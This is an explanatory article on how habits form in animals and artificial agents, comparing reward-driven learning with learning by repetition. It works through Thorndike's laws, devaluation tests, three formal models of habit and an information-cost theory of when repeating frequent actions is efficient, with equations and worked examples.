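# Habit formation in artificial agents: learning by repeating frequent actions compared with learning from reward

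## What a habit is, and how learning by repetition differs from learning by reward

A habit is a behaviour that a familiar situation triggers quickly and automatically, with little thought about what the behaviour will achieve. Someone who reaches for the light switch on entering a room in broad daylight is acting out of habit. Psychologists have studied habits in animals and people for more than a century. An artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions, can learn from reward by strengthening the actions that lead to it. It can also learn by repetition, strengthening the actions it takes often whether or not they are rewarded, which may give it something like a habit.

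Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that most definitions of habit include speed, automaticity and a trigger in the surroundings. Fields differ in how they test for habit. Health psychologists ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, and motor-skill researchers time it. Animal-learning researchers apply a stricter test by checking whether the behaviour continues after its result is no longer worth having. Understanding that test and applying it to machines requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn to collect reward.

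### Agents, rewards and plans

An agent is anything that takes in its situation and chooses an action, such as a rat in a box, a delivery robot, or a language model that decides which piece of software to run next. An agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to choose. For example, a rat's policy might be to press a lever 80% of the time when a lamp is lit and 10% of the time when it is dark. Learning here means a change in the policy.

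Reward is a number that scores the immediate result of an action. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the standard problem as finding a policy that earns high reward over the long run. The problem consists of the situations the agent can meet, the actions it can take, how each action leads from one situation to the next, and the reward in each situation. The reward depends on the agent's state as well as on what it gets. For example, water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

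An agent can learn from reward by storing a cached value for each action in each situation. This value is an estimate of the reward the action brings, which the agent builds up by trial and error. When the situation returns, the agent compares these values and favours the action with the highest. This method, which computer scientists call "model-free", is fast and takes little computation because the agent doesn't need to know why an action brings reward, or even what the action produces.

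Planning with a model takes more work. The agent learns which situation each action leads to, then searches a tree of possible action sequences from its current situation to the results it could reach. Because the search uses the current value of each result, the agent can switch actions without new practice when those values change. Goal-directed control means choosing actions this way, based on their predicted outcomes and how much the agent wants those outcomes now.

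Dolan and Dayan recount an older experiment that illustrates the difference. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt and let them press again, but the lever no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more eagerly than those that had earned water. Because the rats had been thirsty but not short of salt during training, a value cached then would not have favored sodium. The rats had evidently kept some record of what the lever delivered.

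### Thorndike's law of effect and law of exercise

Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) proposed two laws of learning, one in which reward strengthens actions and one in which practice does. It drew on experiments with animals, including cats that had to work a button or latch to get out of a box. Under the first law, the law of effect, an animal connects a response more firmly with a situation when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows the response, and so becomes more likely to repeat it in that situation. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change.

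Under Thorndike's law of exercise, a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation in proportion to the number of times the animal has made it there, and to the average vigour and duration of the connections, whether or not it brings satisfaction. Thorndike concluded that a trainer can teach an animal an act by rewarding it, or by keeping reward and punishment indifferent and getting the animal to perform the act much more often than any other. The law of exercise and the law of effect, which concerns reward, each hold only "other things being equal", and the most important thing to hold equal is the influence of the other law. Thorndike wrote that an indifferent response made often may become more closely connected with a situation than a more satisfying one made rarely. The main worry about habits in machines is likewise that a frequent action can win out over a better one.

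*After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) points out that students often miss how reward works in Thorndike's law of effect. Thorndike held that satisfaction stamped in the bond between situation and response but did not become part of it, and the animal did not come to expect anything. On this view, even a behaviour learned through reward can later run without any reference to reward. The law of effect and the law of exercise produce the same kind of bond and differ only in whether reward or repetition strengthens it.

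Thorndike later gave up most of the law of exercise. Hearst recounts that around 1930 Thorndike asked blindfolded volunteers to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. If practice alone strengthened responses, the lengths a person drew most often at the start should have replaced the others, but they did not. The volunteers improved when Thorndike told them how long each line was. He admitted that he had been wrong and concluded that repetition alone may play some role, but not an important one. The experiment is decent evidence against a strong version of the law but weaker evidence against a modest one, because a blindfolded person's lines presumably vary so much that no single length gets far more practice than similar lengths.

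The law of effect became a foundation of modern reinforcement learning, while the law of exercise was largely forgotten. Elliot Ludvig, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, told The Brown Daily Herald (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward*) that he earned a doctorate in psychology without ever hearing of the law of exercise. He has since helped revive it. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a computer model in which habits form because recently taken actions are strengthened directly.

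The modern versions of the two laws are called reward-driven learning and repetition learning. In reward-driven learning, the outcome of an action determines whether, and how much, the action gains strength. In repetition learning, also called "value-free" in the literature, an action gains strength because the agent took it, regardless of the outcome.

### How experimenters test for a habit

During training, a rat that presses a lever because it wants the food behaves the same as one that presses because the lever is there. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something about the outcome and see whether the pressing changes too.

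Outcome devaluation makes the reward unwanted. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to one of the foods. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the rats eat the food and are then made ill by an injection of lithium chloride. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food earned by pressing the lever, and the control group to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing.

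Each step rules out a simpler explanation. Both groups acquired a food aversion, so illness in general cannot explain a difference between them, and a later check found the two aversions about equally strong. No food arrived in the final test (a procedure called testing "in extinction"), so the rats could not learn at the lever that pressing now led to something nasty. The experimental group still pressed less. Those rats must have combined what they learned at the lever, that pressing brings this food, with what they learned elsewhere, that this food is now bad, which means their pressing was goal-directed.

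More training can reverse this result. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats trained far past mastery kept pressing for the devalued food. Many researchers treat that persistence as the defining mark of a habit. It also appears after shorter training if food becomes available only after varying intervals, so that extra presses earn little extra food. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters less than whether the animal still experiences a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. An overtrained rat no longer experiences that link. This argument is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of repetition, since two rats could make the same number of presses and form habits of different strength.

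Contingency degradation, the other standard test, keeps the reward as attractive as before but stops it from depending on the action. A rat first learns to press for pellets, and the experimenter then makes the pellets equally available whether or not it presses. A goal-directed rat then presses less, while a habitual rat carries on. In the same newspaper interview, Ludvig gives an everyday example of each test using a light switch. Unintentionally flipping the switch on the way into a room corresponds to devaluation, and flipping it when the light is broken corresponds to contingency degradation.

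Both tests share a weakness, which is that they detect goal-directed control and experimenters infer habit from its absence. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object that an animal can fail the tests because it is confused, has forgotten something, or cannot connect what it believes about the outcome with what it wants. A rat may also not have learned that the food is bad. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had since tasted the sucrose again, though Rescorla found an effect without the extra taste. Watson and colleagues add that a study with too few animals will tend to find no difference between groups, which researchers usually interpret as habit.

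Perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices more than their rewards explain, is a more direct sign of learning by repetition. To test for it, an experimenter gives a person or animal the same choice many times, estimates how much past rewards explain each decision, and then checks whether previous choices still help to predict the next one. If the experimenter's account of how rewards affect choices is poor, the effects it misses can look like perseveration.

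### The two learning rules side by side

In mathematical form the two kinds of learning look almost identical. Take an agent in front of a lever. Let Q be its cached value for pressing, and let H be the habit strength of pressing, a number that records how often, weighted toward the recent past, the agent has pressed in this situation. After each press, Q changes according to the reward r, which is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not:

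Q increases by 0.1 × (r − Q)

On each visit to the lever, H changes according to the action a, which is 1 if the agent pressed and 0 if it did something else:

H increases by 0.1 × (a − H)

The two equations differ only in the bracketed terms. In the first, r − Q is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In the second, a − H is the action prediction error, the action taken minus how strongly the agent's history predicted it. The factor 0.1 sets the speed of learning, so each step reduces the error by a tenth.

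Suppose both numbers start at zero and every press brings food. The first press raises each number to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, raising each to 0.19. After n presses, both equal 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.878 after 20 presses. Now suppose the food stops and the agent presses ten more times.

| Point in training | Cached value Q | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
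| After 20 rewarded presses | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| After 5 further presses without reward | 0.519 | 0.928 |
| After 10 further presses without reward | 0.306 | 0.958 |

The reward is steady over the first 20 presses, so Q and H agree to the last decimal and no observer could tell which rule the agent was using. The two values differ only when the outcome changes and the agent keeps pressing. Q then falls by about two thirds, while H continues to rise toward 1.

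The standard devaluation test does not distinguish learning by reward from learning by repetition. Illness in the home cage changes neither Q nor H, because neither number records which food the lever delivers. An agent that relied on cached values would at first press just as much for a poisoned food as for a safe one, and as unrewarded presses lowered Q, it would slow at the same rate for both. A rat that presses less for the poisoned food must therefore be using information beyond Q and H, while a rat that keeps pressing as before could be relying on either.

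This ambiguity has led researchers to disagree about what "habit" means. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) set out the competing views in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. The classic view in psychology treats a habit as an association between a stimulus and a response. A newer view, from computational work, treats it as a stored action value. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues reject the newer view because a stored value is still an estimate of reward. They would class it with planning as goal-directed and keep "habit" for behaviour that involves no estimate of reward. Their division has the advantage of matching the difference between the two equations, but it counts some behaviour that fails the devaluation test as goal-directed.

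The rules also differ in how a behaviour ends. If the agent in the example now does something else on its next ten visits, H for pressing falls from 0.958 to 0.334. Q stays at 0.306, because an agent that does not press learns nothing new about the reward for pressing. A bad outcome is therefore enough to lower a cached value, but habit strength falls only when the agent does something else. Amitai Shenhav, another author of the 2019 model, told The Brown Daily Herald that if habits depend on value, a person can change one by relearning what the outcome is worth, but if they do not, the person has to relearn the behaviour itself.

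Real animals do not behave as if H alone controlled their actions. Balleine and Dezfouli report that even heavily trained rats quickly stop pressing once the lever delivers the devalued food, although under the repetition rule those presses should have strengthened the habit further. They attribute this to goal-directed control suppressing the habit, and point out that animals with damage to the brain network behind goal-directed control tend to keep working for food they will not eat. Any agent that learns by repetition probably needs a similar second controller to be able to stop a habitual action.

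When the habit strength H is zero for every action, the repetition rule gives no reason to prefer any of them, so the first choices have to come from reward, planning, a teacher or chance. After that, a higher H makes an action more likely, and each repeat raises H again. Reward-driven learning contains a similar loop, but it depends on the action's results, so a poor result can break it. Suppose, as in Thorndike's case of the indifferent but frequent response, that an agent pulls a chain worth 0.2 on nine visits out of ten and presses a lever worth 1 on the tenth. In the long run, its cached values settle near 0.2 for the chain and 1 for the lever, but its habit strengths hover around 0.9 and 0.1, the opposite ranking.

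Whether repetition alone can ever produce useful behaviour is therefore an open question, and the answer may depend on who or what supplies the actions that the agent repeats. If it can, the next question is how much computation, time or memory a habit saves compared with working out the best action afresh. An agent's habit will also sometimes conflict with its goal, so it matters which one determines its action and what the agent loses as a result. Much of the clearest thinking has come from models, partly because habits are extremely hard to elicit in people in the laboratory, as Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) remark in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*.

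## Three formal models of habit

The three main formal models of habit each combine goal-directed control with a simpler system that can run without it. In one model, the simpler system stores the reward an action has brought; in another, how often the agent has taken the action; and in the third, which action usually follows which. All three reproduce the finding that an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, so telling them apart requires other observations.

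### Cached values and the more certain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), treat a habit as a cached value. Their simulated rat has to press a lever, which drops food into a tray, and then go to the tray. A planner calculates the value of pressing by searching two steps ahead, while a cache supplies a stored value. The two systems can give different values for the same action, so the model needs an arbitration rule to set how much habit and goal-directed control each contribute to a choice.

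For each action, the agent uses the value from whichever system is less uncertain. Each system keeps a probability distribution over what the action might be worth, and the variance of that distribution measures its uncertainty. Uncertainty here is different from risk. A lever that gives a reward at random half the time is risky, but its value is not uncertain if the system's estimate of the odds is exactly right. The agent then chooses with a "softmax" rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β makes the agent favour the best action more strongly.

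In the simulations, the planner's estimates were more certain early in training. Once the planner learns that the tray holds food, its estimate for pressing the lever changes immediately. The cache learns the value of pressing from the stored value of the next situation, so it has to learn about the tray first. Neither system's estimates ever become completely certain, because both systems gradually discount old evidence to allow for changes in the world. Real search trees are too large to explore in full, so the model also adds some error at each step of the planner's search, and training does not remove it. Looking up a stored value adds no such error. After enough rewarded trials, the cache's estimate for the lever became more certain than the planner's, and pressing stopped responding to devaluation.

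This handover depends on the assumed search error. Without it, the planner would presumably keep control, because it makes better use of the same experience. The assumption helps to explain two exceptions in the rat data. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so the planner has less searching to do, and in the simulation it kept control of that action. When pressing a lever earns one food and pulling a chain earns another, the rat's experience is spread over more actions. The planner kept control even of pressing and pulling in that case, because it uses data more efficiently. Overtrained rats do remain sensitive to devaluation in experiments with two such actions and two foods. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the tray is less persuasive.

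### Habit strengths and an arbiter

*Habits without values* replaces the cache with habit strengths. Collingwood (2025) gives the equations in slightly simplified form in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*. Each habit strength H changes by a fraction of the action prediction error, so H rises toward 1 when the agent takes that action and falls toward 0 when the agent takes another.

Only a separate goal-directed controller uses reward. It updates Q, its estimate of an action's value, in the same way that a cached value is updated. In the original model, however, the controller keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward, such as food or water, so Q can fall as soon as the agent stops wanting food.

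An arbiter then calculates two quantities:

g = √( Σ π(a) × (Q(a) − Q̄)² )

h = √( Σ (H(a) − H̄)² )

The sums run over the available actions. The first quantity, g, measures how much the agent's reward depends on what it does. In that formula, π(a) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a, and Q̄ is the average value under that policy. The other quantity, h, measures how unevenly habit favours the actions, with H̄ as the plain average of the habit strengths. Together they set w, the share of control that goes to habit:

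w = 1 / (1 + exp(w_g × g − w_h × h − w_0))

The constants w_g, w_h and w_0 set how much each influence counts. Habit's share falls as g rises and grows as h rises. The overall drive toward an action is a weighted sum,

D(a) = w × β_h × H(a) + (1 − w) × β_g × Q(a)

and the agent chooses by applying the softmax rule to D. The constants β_h and β_g put habit strengths and values on a common scale. Daw and colleagues' rule gives each value estimate to a single winner, whereas this one blends the two systems on every choice.

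Because g depends on the agent's own policy, it shrinks when the agent nearly always does the same thing, even if the alternatives are worth much more or much less. Repetition therefore weakens goal-directed control in two ways, by raising h and by lowering g. This resembles Dickinson's argument that an overtrained rat presses a lever so steadily that it no longer experiences a link between pressing and food.

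Balleine and Dezfouli are sceptical of arbiters in general. They point out that nobody knows whether anything in the brain regulates the two systems in this way, and that a fast habit might finish before goal-directed control has started. Bogacz's DopAct model, which Collingwood also describes, has no separate arbiter. It treats habit as a prior expectation about how vigorously the agent will act in a situation, and combines that expectation with a prediction of the reward that each level of vigour would bring. It gives more weight to whichever of the two is less variable. The agent still learns habit strengths, but the model weighs them by uncertainty, much as Daw and colleagues do.

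### Why long training keeps the agent at a lever that no longer pays

Miller and colleagues describe a simulation in which lever A gave a reward with probability 0.5 and lever B never did. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swapped. The goal-directed controller soon learned that B was now better, but the habit strength for A stayed higher than for B until the agent was choosing B fairly consistently, long after the swap. The weight on goal-directed control had fallen as the habit grew, and it rose again after the swap.

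A worked example, with illustrative settings rather than those of the published simulations, shows why the length of training matters. Each visit closes 1% of the gap in habit strength, w_g is 10, w_h is 5, w_0 is zero, and both β_h and β_g are 5. Lever A is worth 0.5 and lever B is worth nothing. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent took A on every training visit. The last two rows show the agent's first choice after the goal-directed controller has fully learned about a change.

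| | After 20 training visits | After 500 training visits |
|---|---|---|
| Habit strength of A | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Habit's share of control, w | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Chance of choosing A before any change | 89% | 99% |
| Chance of choosing A when B is worth 0.5 and A nothing | 18% | 99% |
| Chance of choosing A when both are worth the same | 64% | 99% |

Before the values of A and B swap, the briefly trained and heavily trained agents behave much alike. Afterwards, the briefly trained agent mostly moves to B, while the heavily trained one stays with A. Its goal-directed controller correctly assigns B a higher value, but habit has almost all the control over its choices.

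The bottom row covers both standard tests for habit. Devaluing the food makes lever A worth nothing, like B. Contingency degradation makes the food equally available whatever the agent does, so both options are worth 0.5. In either case the options have equal value, and only habit favours A. The agent still mildly prefers A if the habit is weak, and its behaviour doesn't change if the habit is strong. *Habits without values* reports that behaviour in its simulations also became insensitive to both changes.

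With these illustrative settings, the heavily trained agent would probably never recover, because it tries lever B only about once in a hundred visits, too rarely to weaken the habit for A. The agent in the published reversal simulation did recover, so the same equations can produce either a delay or a lasting failure to recover, depending on the constants.

The model also explains why some reward schedules produce habits faster than others. On a ratio schedule, the number of presses determines the amount of food. If one press in ten produces a pellet on average, doubling the rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles the food from two pellets a minute to four. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after a variable wait. If the wait averages 30 seconds, the same doubling raises the food only from about 1.8 pellets a minute to 1.9. *Habits without values* extends the model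 to such cases by letting the agent choose a rate of pressing. On the interval schedule, different rates bring nearly the same reward, so g is low and habit takes control sooner.

The same equations also produce perseveration. Each choice slightly raises the habit strength of the chosen action and lowers that of the others, so the action is more likely to be repeated whether or not it was rewarded. People and animals show this tendency when they choose repeatedly between the same options. Cached values alone would not produce it, because an unrewarded choice lowers the value of the chosen action and makes a repeat less likely.

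### Habits as action sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012), explain habits as learned sequences of actions selected by a single goal-directed system. With practice, actions that regularly follow one another join into a unit, called a macro action. The agent chooses a macro action by predicting its outcome. Once it starts, each action triggers the next, and the agent neither checks its surroundings nor evaluates the steps. Melnikoff and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the cup have become a single action, making tea.

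The motivation comes partly from experiments on practised sequences. People and animals that press buttons in a fixed, repeating order become so fast that they often press the next button before its light comes on. In one study that Dezfouli and Balleine describe, a monkey learned to press three lit buttons in order. When the experimenters moved the third button, the monkey still pressed the old position on the first trial and sometimes on the second.

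An agent should form a sequence when the time it saves is worth more than the reward it loses through mistakes. Suppose action A1 leads to either of two situations with equal probability. In one, A2 is the best next action. In the other, A2 earns one drop of juice, while a different action would earn two. Always following A1 with A2 therefore loses half a drop on average. In general, the loss is the average amount by which the second action falls short of the best action available at that point.

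The benefit of a sequence is the time it saves multiplied by the agent's average reward per unit of time. In Dezfouli and Balleine's simulation of the button task, a deliberate decision takes 400 milliseconds and the next step of a sequence takes 100, so each skipped decision saves 0.3 seconds. An agent earning one drop a second gains 0.3 drops, which is less than the half-drop loss. An agent earning two drops a second gains 0.6 drops, so it should form the sequence. On this account, habits form more easily when rewards are plentiful and when the best next action hardly depends on what happens in between.

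The agent can estimate the cost from reward prediction errors it has already computed, without searching through every pair of actions. But while a sequence runs, the agent computes no such errors for the steps inside it, so its cost estimate does not change. Only a fall in the average reward can then break up the sequence. The agent therefore needs to know its environment well before it forms a sequence, and the simulations ensured this by starting with a high cost estimate and revising it slowly.

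Dezfouli and Balleine simulated a rat that could press a lever or go to the food tray. After 3,000 choices, the rat still evaluated each action separately, and devaluing the food immediately reduced its pressing. After 9,000 choices, going to the tray and then pressing the lever had become a single unit. The rat then kept pressing after devaluation until the lack of food lowered the average reward enough to break the unit apart. Omission, a harsher form of contingency degradation in which food arrives without a press and each press delays it, gave a similar result. After brief training the rat learned not to press, but after long training it kept pressing until the unit broke apart.

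### Observations that can tell the models apart

The standard devaluation test cannot distinguish cached values from habit strengths, because neither includes information about which food the lever delivers. The models make different predictions in other situations.

| Observation | Cached values | Habit strengths | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation after long training, with no food in the test | Action persists | Action persists | Steps inside a sequence persist |
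| Omission after long training | Action declines as its value falls | Action persists until goal-directed control produces other choices often enough | Action persists until average reward falls |
| Long practice that never brings reward | No habit | Habit forms | No sequence forms, because saved time is worth nothing |
| Devaluing the outcome of a whole practised sequence | No immediate change | No immediate change from habit | The agent chooses the sequence less at once |

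Omission results are hard to explain with cached values because the animal experiences the consequences of every press. Pressing delays the food and waiting brings it, so the value of pressing should fall and the value of waiting should rise. In an experiment that Dezfouli and Balleine report, moderately trained rats had earned 120 deliveries of sugar solution and overtrained rats 360. The sugar then arrived free every ten seconds, but for half of the rats each press delayed it by ten seconds. Moderately trained rats in the delay condition pressed less than controls that received sugar at the same times regardless of pressing, but overtrained rats did not. With 32 rats, the experiment could have missed a real effect in the overtrained group. However, the effect of the delay differed significantly between the two levels of training, which is stronger evidence than the null result alone.

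A defender of cached values can answer that long, stable training slows learning, so the old values change slowly. Dezfouli and Balleine object that slow learning cannot explain devaluation, since the animal gets no feedback in that test. This objection seems weak, because caching already explains devaluation and slow learning has to explain only omission. A better objection is that overtrained rats quickly stop pressing once the lever delivers the devalued food. If their values changed that slowly, another system would have to cause the quick stop, though a model based on habit strengths would also need another system to explain it.

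The prediction about whole sequences has some direct support. Dezfouli and Balleine cite a study by Ostlund and colleagues in which rats learned to make two responses in one order for one food and in the opposite order for another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats performed its sequence less in a test without food. Both sequences contained the same two responses, so separate strengths or values for each response could not explain the difference. The rats must have selected the sequence as a unit with its own outcome.

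Sequences and habit strengths are compatible, since repetition could join the actions together. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fitted such a model to behaviour and found that habitual sequences grew stronger through repetition alone. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a test by Morris and Cushman in which cached values and action sequences both contributed to people's choices. The data so far are consistent with different habits having different mechanisms.

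### The case for keeping cached values

The best argument for cached values is that they explain why habits are usually sensible. In Daw and colleagues' model, habit and planning both estimate long-run reward, and the agent relies on cached values when they are likely to be more accurate. Habit strengths are not estimates of reward, so a system that uses them is useful only if something else has already chosen good actions.

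Cached values also fit evidence that past reward influences people's choices separately from their current goals. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* argues that learning from cached values offers a way to separate habit from goal-directed behaviour in people, which is otherwise hard. Melnikoff and colleagues summarise the social experiment by Hackel and colleagues, in which participants more often returned to partners who had rewarded them, independently of what they now knew about a partner's value. Melnikoff and colleagues also report a study by McCloskey and Johnson in which people judged everyday behaviours more automatic when the behaviours were more rewarding and when they had repeated them more.

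Supporters of habit strengths reply that reward makes people repeat an action, and that the repetition forms the habit. This could explain much of the link between reward and automaticity, but it is less convincing where reward predicts automaticity alongside repetition. As a compromise, repetition could strengthen a habit faster when reward follows. Melnikoff and colleagues describe this as part of the usual psychological view, although *Habits without values* leaves it out.

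Supporters have other evidence. According to Collingwood, some studies found no correlation between measures of cached-value learning and measures of habit strength, and some evidence suggests that using cached values may take as much effort as planning, although habits are supposed to save effort. Miller and colleagues add that brain imaging tends to find cached-value learning and planning in overlapping regions, mostly those that goal-directed behaviour needs. Brain damage separates habit from goal-directed behaviour much more cleanly. Researchers have also begun to look in the brain for action prediction errors, which habit strengths require but cached values do not.

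Some of this dispute is about the word "habit", since Miller and colleagues count cached values as goal-directed. The factual disagreement is about why an overtrained action persists when it no longer brings reward. The omission results favour habit strengths or sequences over cached values as the explanation, at least in rats.

### Why repetition alone cannot find a good action

Habit strengths have a weakness that cached values do not. Consider an agent with two levers and no goal-directed controller. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives the equations for such an agent. Both habit strengths start at 0.5 and change by the same rule as before, and the agent chooses by softmax. If x is the habit strength of lever A, then lever B has strength 1 − x, and the chance of choosing A is

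p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (2x − 1)))

On each visit, x changes on average by α × (p − x), where α is the learning rate. Neither expression includes reward, so the agent would behave the same way if the levers were swapped.

At x = 0.5 the agent chooses each lever half the time. By chance, one lever will soon take a small lead. If β is less than 2, a lead in habit strength produces a smaller lead in choices, so the habit fades and doesn't last. If β is more than 2, the lead grows. At β = 5, the agent ends up choosing one lever about 99% of the time. Because the equations are the same for both levers, that lever is the wrong one in half of all runs. With ten levers, only one of which pays, the agent would settle on the right one in about a tenth of the runs in which it settled at all.

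In the full model, the goal-directed controller steers the agent toward its goals. The habit system counts every past action, whichever system chose it. Miller and colleagues describe how choices that the goal-directed controller makes often enough therefore become habits. Bad choices become habits in the same way. Wendy Wood, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, told The Brown Daily Herald that many researchers assume all habits begin as goal-directed actions, whereas this model allows them to form from repeated actions that never achieved a goal.

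A slow habit system gives the goal-directed controller time to correct its early mistakes. Suppose each visit to a lever closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the lever's value and its target, but only a hundredth of the gap for its habit strength. After 20 visits to a lever that always gives a reward, the value has covered 88% of the distance and the habit strength only 18%. By the time the habit is strong enough to influence behavior, the controller has made most of the choices behind it after learning which lever is better. If habit strengths changed as quickly as values, the agent's first guesses would shape the habit before the agent had learned whether they were good.

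## Theory of when repeating frequent actions is efficient

Gershman (2020) proposed in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* that repeating frequent actions is efficient because an agent that favours them needs less information about its situation to act. The common explanation is that repetition saves thinking. Gershman objected that looking up an action's habit strength probably takes no less computation than looking up a cached estimate of its reward, and the estimate is more useful for earning reward. An agent that already stores these estimates has no obvious use for a second record of how often it takes each action.

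Repetition may also have two other uses. An agent that is unsure what its actions are worth can use its past choices as a guide. An agent that keeps track of what it usually does can learn from actions that another controller chose.

### What it costs to respond to the situation

A policy is simple if the agent does much the same thing everywhere, and complex if its actions depend on the details of each situation. A policy's complexity is different from the amount of computation needed to find it. In Gershman's example, the shortest route between two distant cities may be hard to compute but consist mostly of staying on one highway, while a short drive across Boston may be easy to plan but full of turns. The drive across Boston is the more complex policy and takes more memory.

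The mutual information between situations and actions measures this complexity:

I = Σ P(s) × π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / P(a) )

The sum runs over all situations s and actions a. P(s) is how often situation s comes up, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a there, and P(a) is how often it takes action a overall. If the agent ignores its situation, π(a|s) equals P(a) for every s and a, so every logarithm is zero and the actions carry no information about the situation. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

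The agent then maximises its average reward minus a charge for information:

Σ P(s) × π(a|s) × Q(s,a) − (1/β) × I

Here Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s, and 1/β is the reward deducted per nat of information. Replacing this deduction with a fixed limit on information leads to the same kind of solution, with β depending on the limit. The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* explains that this theory describes how to lose as little as possible when sending messages at a limited rate.

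### Deriving the best policy

The derivation is easier if we first replace P(a) in the information penalty with a separate distribution ρ(a) that the agent can choose freely.

Start by holding ρ fixed. In each situation, the agent has to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximise the sum of π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a))]. At the best choice, the agent gains nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another, so the derivative with respect to π(a|s) must be the same for every action. That derivative is Q(s,a) − (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/ρ(a)) − 1/β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving gives

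π(a|s) = ρ(a) × exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now hold the policy fixed and choose ρ. The charge computed with ρ exceeds the true mutual information by Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/ρ(a)), divided by β. This excess is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ(a) equals P(a). The best ρ is therefore the agent's own overall frequency of each action, and the solution is

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × exp(βQ(s,a))

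This is the softmax rule with an extra factor for how often the agent takes the action. On a logarithmic scale, each action's score is βQ(s,a) + ln P(a). When β is 2, an action that the agent takes four times as often as another gains the equivalent of ln 4 / 2, or about 0.69, units of reward.

P(a) and the policy depend on each other, so a computer finds the solution by updating them in turn. Each round makes common actions more likely, as repetition learning does, but it also weights every action by its reward.

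### When always doing the same thing is optimal

Consider an agent that chooses between two actions, A and B. In 90% of situations, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and the rewards are reversed in the other 10%. The perfect policy takes A in the common situations and B in the rare ones. Its average reward is 1, and its actions carry 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.325 nats of information about the situation. Always choosing A gives an average reward of 0.9, and the actions carry no information about the situation.

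To see when always choosing A is best, imagine an agent that takes B only very rarely. In the common situations, the solution multiplies B's small probability by about exp(−β). In the rare ones, it multiplies it by about exp(β). One round of the alternation therefore multiplies the overall frequency of B by

0.9 × exp(−β) + 0.1 × exp(β)

Taking B is not worthwhile when this factor is at most 1. The factor equals 1 when exp(β) is 1 or 9 and is smaller in between, so always choosing A is optimal whenever β is at most ln 9, or about 2.20. The objective is concave, so no other policy can reach a higher peak. At β = 2.20, the penalty per nat is about 0.46 units of reward.

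| β | How often the agent takes A overall | Chance of B in a rare situation | Average reward | Information in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 or less | 100% | 0% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 97% | 26% | 0.924 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 94% | 55% | 0.953 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 91% | 94% | 0.993 | 0.285 |
| No charge for information | 90% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.325 |

If the agent could only choose between always taking A and the perfect policy, it should switch at β = 3.25, where the penalty for using information equals the 0.1 of reward that the information adds. A policy that sometimes takes B in the rare situations starts to beat both at a β well below 3.25.

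An ordinary softmax rule without the P(a) factor does worse here. At β = 2 it picks the better action 88% of the time in every situation, so it earns 0.88 on average, and its actions carry 0.129 nats of information about the situation. Always choosing A earns more and needs no information about the situation.

The result depends heavily on the size of the reward in the exceptions. If B yields 5 instead of 1 in the rare situations, always choosing A is optimal only for β up to about 0.18, where the penalty per nat is more than five units of reward. An action that is usually right is therefore not necessarily an efficient habit.

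### Whether people follow the formula

Gershman tested the formula on existing data from 91 people who learned which action went with each picture, and from 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. If people follow the formula, ln P(a) should have a weight of 1 in their choices. When Gershman let the weight vary between people, 89% of the estimates in the first group and 96% in the second fell between 0.5 and 1.5. People with the simplest policies earned less than they could have according to the formula. For these fits, Gershman calculated P(a) from only the last five trials, so a short-lived tendency to repeat actions could account for some of the result.

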